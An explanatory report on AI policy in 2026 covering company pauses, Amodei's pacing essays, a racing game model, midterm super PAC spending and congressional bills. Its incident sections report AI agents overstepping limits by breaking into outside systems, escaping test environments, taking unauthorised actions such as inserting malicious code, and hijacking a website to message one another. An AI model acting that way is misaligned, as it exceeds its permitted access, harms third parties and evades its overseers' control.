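Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that advocates keep trying to persuade governments that have little interest in AI safety, but also look for measures that reduce AI risk and "genuinely serve" a goal the government already has. A minister who cares about economic growth may pay for AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against an engineered virus. One who cares about national security may want plans for responding to a large cyberattack and officials who can test models. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the government's existing goal must be real, which partly answers Leicht's objection to rebranding.

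The US institute's survival under a new name supports this approach. Lutnick kept its tests because they were useful to a government worried about China and hackers. The approach helps less with measures that have no second purpose, such as a limit on training runs. For those measures, Whittlestone advises advocates to write detailed proposals in advance and wait until politicians become interested, as California's officials did with parts of SB 1047.

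Trump later revived some of what he had revoked. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that it concentrates on cybersecurity. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One (2026), and the White House abandoned a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final text forbids agencies to require licences for AI products. Developers may legally decline Trump's request, whereas reporting was mandatory under Biden's order.

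## The incidents of 2026 and the promises to slow down

The order Trump signed in June 2026 came after two months of alarm about what AI could do to computer networks. In April Anthropic began showing selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Soon afterwards OpenAI started briefing officials from several countries, including Canada, Britain and Australia, on the hacking abilities of its own models. It planned to release one version widely with strong safeguards and to offer a more permissive one to people who defend networks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

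For a few weeks, the US government imposed restrictions on AI companies rather than only making requests. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed Trump's executive order as a step in the right direction but objected that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, Future of Life Institute, 2026).

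### Break-ins during tests

Over the summer, companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real systems. OpenAI's agents had entered OpenAI's internal systems and Hugging Face's, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, though the comparison is fair only if the institute tested both models equally.

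Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another, and that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet.

For years advocates had warned about agents that pursue a badly specified goal against their makers' wishes, and the incidents of 2026 gave them examples from the leading companies. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so people could still disagree about how much the incidents mattered. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax".

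### The first pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow development of Astra, its next model, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra's hacking abilities had triggered a requirement in OpenAI's preparedness framework, first published in 2023. Since January, SB 53 had allowed California to fine large developers for breaking their published safety plans. So this may have been the only slowdown of the summer that was legally enforceable, although the fine would have been trivial for OpenAI.

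Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The company had never before paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate such "pacing". By early September Anthropic had paused some training too, after a cybersecurity test by the British institute.

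These pauses were a change in conduct, but they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after promising to slow it down. Irwin reported that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned".

### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted seven messages on X explaining why he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that many executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press admitted privately that they were afraid.

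Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing for different reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) adds that Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%, and that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These statements are strong evidence that people at Anthropic understood the case for catastrophe and continued their work anyway.

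Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days. View counts include repeat visits and people who scrolled past, so the true audience was smaller, but it was still far larger than any the protest groups had reached.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

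Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

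He also explained why he had not supported the 2023 pause letter. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Many advocates would answer that a slowdown in 2023 would have left more time for this research.

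Sam Altman promised the same day to let evaluators into OpenAI on similar terms. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no such commitment, as Lau and colleagues note. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also approved of it. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI can send their evaluators away whenever they like. By the end of November, Anthropic had acted on its promise and begun working with its evaluators. OpenAI's promise had a worse start, because within three weeks the company had fired three safety employees, including its contact for METR.

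### The president's accord

On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A few hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had done things nobody asked them to do while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they found keys that developers use to reach Department of Education data, and in another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies found no leak of private information, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

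OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI advanced. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Withholding a model was a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter. Still, OpenAI alone would decide which safeguards were good enough and when the pause should end.

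In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On the 19th he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint someone to oversee AI, and promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes an accord in which companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, teams to check them, independent auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. The companies also agreed to guard against models entering systems they were not supposed to enter. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'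 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that the whole arrangement depends on companies' own controls, audits and boards.

The accord did not require any company to slow down, which probably explains how Huang could sign it within three weeks of rejecting a slowdown, and why Trump could combine it with support for building more data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

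Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety and told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force. The 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors will be an early test of the accord. An auditor has reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it, and nobody has the power to act on a bad report.

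Attempts to create enforceable duties came from outside the accord. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, while safety bills stalled in Congress. Even so, the accord led Trump to go, within a month, from calling the danger a hoax to signing a public statement about it. On the scale of influence, the accord will count as a new institution if the oversight board gets staff and a task, and as changed conduct if the audits alter what companies do.

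### The promises of 30 November

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion. He announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

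Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland admits that the model slightly underestimates the effect.

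The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, and the January run can use whatever they discover before then. On this reasoning, moving 100 people away from frontier research may matter more than delaying the run.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned the pause, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the next stage anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Anthropic's evaluators are better placed to settle the question, if the company lets them publish what they find.

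Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it at every step, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result doesn't independently confirm his.

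The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can exceed 14 days, but it stays small because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. None of these measures would add close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would make a real difference.

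In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants legislators to require measures including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He wants government to be able to block the training or use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. These proposals show much stronger support for regulation than his lukewarm 2024 letter on SB 1047. The change fits the view that competition was the main obstacle, because such limits would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

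OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could exceed a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal is so far a public statement, and it will not bind any company until several agree on what to measure.

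Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies could keep within a limit on perplexity and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Nobody has found a measure for AI as simple as the tonnes of CFCs that regulators could count under the ozone treaty.

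### When a convinced leader still races

Coxon described people who race because they think their rivals would be worse. A simple game with two companies shows how this works. Two of the game's numbers come from RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who was defending Anthropic's strategy. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Company A believes there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it races and reaches superintelligence first, but only a 60% chance if company B gets there first. If both race, either is equally likely to win, so A puts the chance at 70%. If both slow down, they have time for safety work and the chance is 90%. B sees the same situation with the names reversed.

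Winning also brings money and power. Suppose A's score is the percentage chance of avoiding catastrophe, plus a prize for winning. A prize of 30 means A would accept a 30-percentage-point fall in that chance in exchange for certain victory. When both companies make the same choice, each expects half the prize.

| What the companies do | A's payoff with no prize | With a prize of 10 | With a prize of 30 |
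|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 90 | 95 | 105 |
| A races, B slows down | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Both race | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| A slows down, B races | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no prize, A cares only about safety, but its best choice still depends on B. A should slow down if B does, because 90 beats 80, and race if B races, because 70 beats 60. The companies can therefore end up racing even though both would prefer to slow down together.

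A needs to be confident that B will slow down too. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 60 + 30*p* to A on average and racing is worth 70 + 10*p*, so slowing down is better only when *p* is above one half. With a prize of 10, *p* must be above three quarters. A matching pledge such as Altman's helps by raising *p*, but only as far as the other company believes it.

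With a prize of 30, however, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Both companies race and get 85, when they could have had 105 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and pledges alone cannot solve it, because each company gains by breaking its own.

Verification can solve this problem if B makes its restraint depend on A's. Suppose evaluators inside A might reveal that it had secretly resumed racing, and B would then race too. If A is caught in time, it gets 85 rather than 110. If the chance of that is *q*, cheating is worth 110 − 25*q* on average, which falls below 105 once *q* is above one fifth. In this example even fairly unreliable inspection is enough, so Amodei had good reason to begin with evaluators. A law with large fines could also work, by making the prize smaller.

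The example includes only A and B. A third developer that ignored the agreement might overtake them both while they slowed down, which would lower the 90% chance. If that chance fell below 70%, even perfectly verified restraint would be worse than racing.

### Antitrust law and China

American law makes it risky for companies to match each other's slowdowns. Within about a week of Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown, and asked to represent other customers.

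Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to supply less or delay better products. A company may slow down on its own or follow a rival's example, but a promise to slow down if the rival does too starts to look like an agreement. The game shows that these conditional promises are the useful ones. Musk and Hassabis only endorsed an essay, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit could still make company lawyers wary of anything firmer. Amodei had anticipated the problem when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. A law that set the same limits for everyone would remove the problem.

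The third developer most often mentioned is Chinese. Trump and Xi Jinping met in September and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The White House also announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Amodei, by contrast, argues that the American lead leaves room for precautions.

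The two presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The talks have produced public statements and a hotline that might help after an accident. Neither government has offered to let the other check what its companies are training.

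### What moved the companies

The incidents best explain the timing of the promises to slow down. OpenAI paused training twice within three months, each time after learning that its agents had misbehaved outside the company. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons, and Coxon thought such warning shots had made agreements between American companies more likely. But Amodei's other reason was the speed of progress, and he announced a delay in November even though there had been no new incident.

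Employees had been pressing for restraint for months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Amodei signed, eventually gathered 1,386 signatures from the frontier companies. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who had named AI as his main worry in 2011. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 that a company cannot easily defy its researchers when they act together, and this time many researchers wanted restraint. But the incidents had influenced the employees too, since the statement came after the Hugging Face break-in.

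Politicians may also have had some effect. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened companies with Senate action just over a week before OpenAI announced its slower pace. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democratic minority, had little power to carry out the threat, so it probably mattered less than the break-in.

Dave Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, suspects commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for a slowdown. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace. Karpf therefore doubts that the industry should police itself.

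That does not fully explain why Altman agreed within hours, since a slowdown would have kept OpenAI behind. Safety may instead have become good for business in general. Fortune (2026) observed in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look more careful. Customers do not want agents that break into other people's systems, and neither do investors, who want to avoid the lawsuits.

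Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests shareholders did not expect a six-week delay to cost the company much.

Earlier advocacy influenced what the companies did more than when they did it. Amodei still thought the best-known demand, the 2023 call for a six-month pause, had made little sense. But OpenAI slowed Astra because of a framework it had published before anyone needed it, and companies across the industry had adopted such frameworks partly because governments and advocates pressed for them at the Seoul summit. When Amodei wanted evaluators, METR already existed and knew how to examine a company's models. Without that preparation, companies would probably still have reacted to the break-ins,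 but perhaps only by fixing the flaws their agents had used.

### Stop, or keep the careful company ahead

Advocates agree that the companies have shifted their position, but they disagree about whether a company like Anthropic should be racing at all. Amodei defends it with an argument he calls a "race to the top". When people turn down a job at another company because Anthropic does something responsible, he asks them to tell that company why. He says that after a few such conversations, the company almost always takes more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

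Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei admits that a company can lead by example from second place, so Mowshowitz sees less reason for it to be first.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants the companies to stop. In September he compared them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to about 50. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate a takeoff in self-improvement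 from extreme capability. Anthropic's wait of 14 days per generation would then total 84 days.

Supporters of Anthropic answer with RogerDearnaley's figures. If the world has an 80% chance with the careful company in front and 60% with anyone else, the careful company should not drop out alone. The argument depends on the gap between those numbers, and people who want a stop think the gap is much smaller. Suppose the chance is 62% with Anthropic in front and 60% with a rival, and the rest of the example is unchanged. If there is no prize for winning, Anthropic should then slow down first even if it sees only a 4% chance that its rival will follow.

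Little evidence exists about the size of this gap. Anthropic has given evaluators access and moved staff to safety work, but its model Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions that the British institute recorded. Anthropic and its rivals all have an incentive to think well of themselves, and at most one of them can be the safest.

Lifland partly agrees with both sides. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so no American company or law could achieve it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He and Amodei both want compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government able to block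 dangerous models. They disagree mainly about whether to pause research before there is a deal with China.

That disagreement is partly about how rivals would respond, which a company could test. Irving proposes a pause that ends if nobody joins it. A leading company that tried this would lose some of its lead but learn whether the others were waiting for someone to go first.

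## The 2026 midterm elections and the bills in Congress

Unlike a pledge, a law could bind every AI company at once. In 2026 the AI industry and its critics both spent heavily to influence Congress, which might pass such a law. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and will take over in January. By early December three serious bills on frontier AI were circulating, but Congress had passed none.

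### How Leading the Future planned to win

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, launched in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces its method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured rules it disliked, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

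The method works more by scaring members of Congress than by swaying voters. A member considering an AI bill can expect little reward at the next election if few voters follow the subject. If the bill might also draw millions of dollars in hostile advertising, working on something else is safer. The super PAC needs to defeat only one or two people for others to notice, and its unspent money is also a threat. But the method depends on voters not minding where the money comes from.

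The network started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The donors wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. Their reasoning, as summarised in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to groups active in AI politics, is that AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects established companies and helps China.

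### The groups that answered

Public First appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and, like its rival, has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The gift may still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for lobbying and staff can free other donors' money for them.

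Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed the industry's candidates. Gage classes them as AI populists and warns that the usual label, "pro-safety", hides how much they differ from Public First. According to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Tomorrow Together backs candidates who want to regulate data centres as well as AI. Anthropic, Public First's best-known backer, agrees with the populists about testing models, but it needs data centres to build its own, so they have opposite interests in how much the industry builds.

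Anthropic's role bothered people who otherwise wanted regulation. The company was helping to decide who would write rules it would have to obey, and it might steer Congress towards rules that suited it better than its competitors. Sledge treats Public First and Leading the Future as two halves of one industry's spending. Public First replies that it supports tighter rules than its rival does. Those rules would also bind Anthropic, and without money from the company and its staff, the advocates would have had much less to counter the spending of Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman.

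### One primary in New York

The largest fight was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, whose count is slightly lower, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries.

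Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore beat the candidate it had chosen as an example, but the winner also supported regulation. The defeat was expensive for Public First. $15 million was not enough to win the race, though a single race with several candidates is too little evidence to judge what effect the advertising had.

There is little sign that legislators were frightened, if that was the purpose. In July, a month after Bores lost, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the most ambitious federal bill on frontier AI up to that point. Fear may have kept other legislators from writing bills, but nobody can count the bills that were never written. The July bill also included a limit on state laws, which the industry wanted, so sponsoring it was less risky than sponsoring the RAISE Act had been.

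The industry became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future was spending mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Candidates in close races may not want help from an unpopular industry.

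### The money and the results

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal candidates, according to Transformer's tracker, which Gage cites. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. A second tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the two evidently count different groups or payments. The committees had to file post-election reports by 3 December, and late spending could raise both totals.

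Advocates had complained for years that industry would always outspend them, but in these races it did not. However, both trackers leave out lobbying, overheads and elections for state office. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end, so it seems to have spent most of its $100 million. The tracker shows much less, possibly because of these omissions.

Its most expensive competitive race in the general election was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that AI and crypto super PACs won every race in which their candidate was certain to win, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman had already said in October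 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted six and five candidates respectively, and all of them lost. Public First did less well. Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reports that most of the Republicans that either its network or Leading the Future backed in the closest races lost.

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice.

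### Why the effect of the money is unclear

Democrats gained across the country, which alone could explain much of this record. Republicans funded by the safety side lost along with Republicans funded by the industry, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. A group that opposed Republicans in 2026 would have looked successful even if its advertising changed no votes.

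The eleven defeats out of eleven are also less impressive than they sound, because the candidates may have been likely to lose anyway. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the super PACs' involvement, all eleven would lose about 31% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, all eleven would lose about 9% of the time. These figures treat the races as independent, but a national swing moves candidates of the same party together, which makes a sweep more likely. Super PACs also tend to target candidates who are already in trouble.

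The exit poll doesn't settle the matter either. Voters could name several major factors, and Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more of them cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about an electricity bill gave the same answer as someone worried about extinction. It also didn't show which way the concern influenced people's votes.

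The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because they had no candidate or party label attached. But they aren't a representative sample, since residents are most likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong. They also show that people will vote against a data centre near their homes, but don't show whether they would vote for limits on training a model.

A strategy of scaring politicians, though, depends less on the exact number of votes than on what politicians believe. After November, incumbents had little reason to think that Leading the Future could end their careers over an AI bill, and some reason to worry about siding with the data centres.

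### A bill that began by overriding the states

Changes to one bill between June and November showed which way Congress was moving. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her.

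On 4 June they published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the draft took much from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the deadlines for reporting incidents. The draft went further by requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors to judge both whether a company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company had followed it. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law could win their jobs back with double back pay. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, a statutory basis and $100 million a year, ten times what Congress had once allowed it.

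In return, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

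### The July version

Seven weeks later, just after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican sponsor, cited the breakout as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Peters of California, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the text, which is fairly good evidence that advocates caused some of the changes.

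The bill sorted developers into tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish information about each new model. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. The largest, with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion, would need an independent organisation that continuously assessed their safety and could see unredacted records at any time.

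The most important addition let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe meant at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless officials made a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court, and those that disobeyed one could be fined $10 million a day.

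Auditors would have applied an unusual safety standard, under which a company's precautions were adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An auditor who expected enormous benefits could therefore have accepted a considerable chance of disaster.

The clause on state laws became narrower in one way after what Trahan's office described as feedback on the draft. It now covered only rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. But those were exactly the subjects advocates had won on, and the summary named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The summary also gave no expiry date for the clause.

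The FRONTIER Act dropped the protection for whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the new enforcement powers but objected to this omission and to preemption. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their jobs for it. A second essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, finds that only one line, in the bill's definitions, creates the post of the official who would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the reports.

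### September: many bills and no vote

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, committees had approved eleven AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

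The Senate was no quicker, even in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators said they did not expect any of these proposals to advance. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had failed to get a vote on their licensing plan in 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their new bill. Later that month, Senate Republicans blocked two safety bills.

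Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock to members' failure to agree on what to do and to President Trump's opposition to regulation. His opposition probably made agreement harder. Seven weeks before an election, Republican leaders had little to gain from dividing their party over a bill he might refuse to sign.

By then the advocates had largely settled what to ask for. Although they did not all agree about pausing development, safety, consumer and family groups were jointly telling the Senate that government should set binding standards and require independent audits, and that a federal law should let states go further.

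### Anthropic's draft

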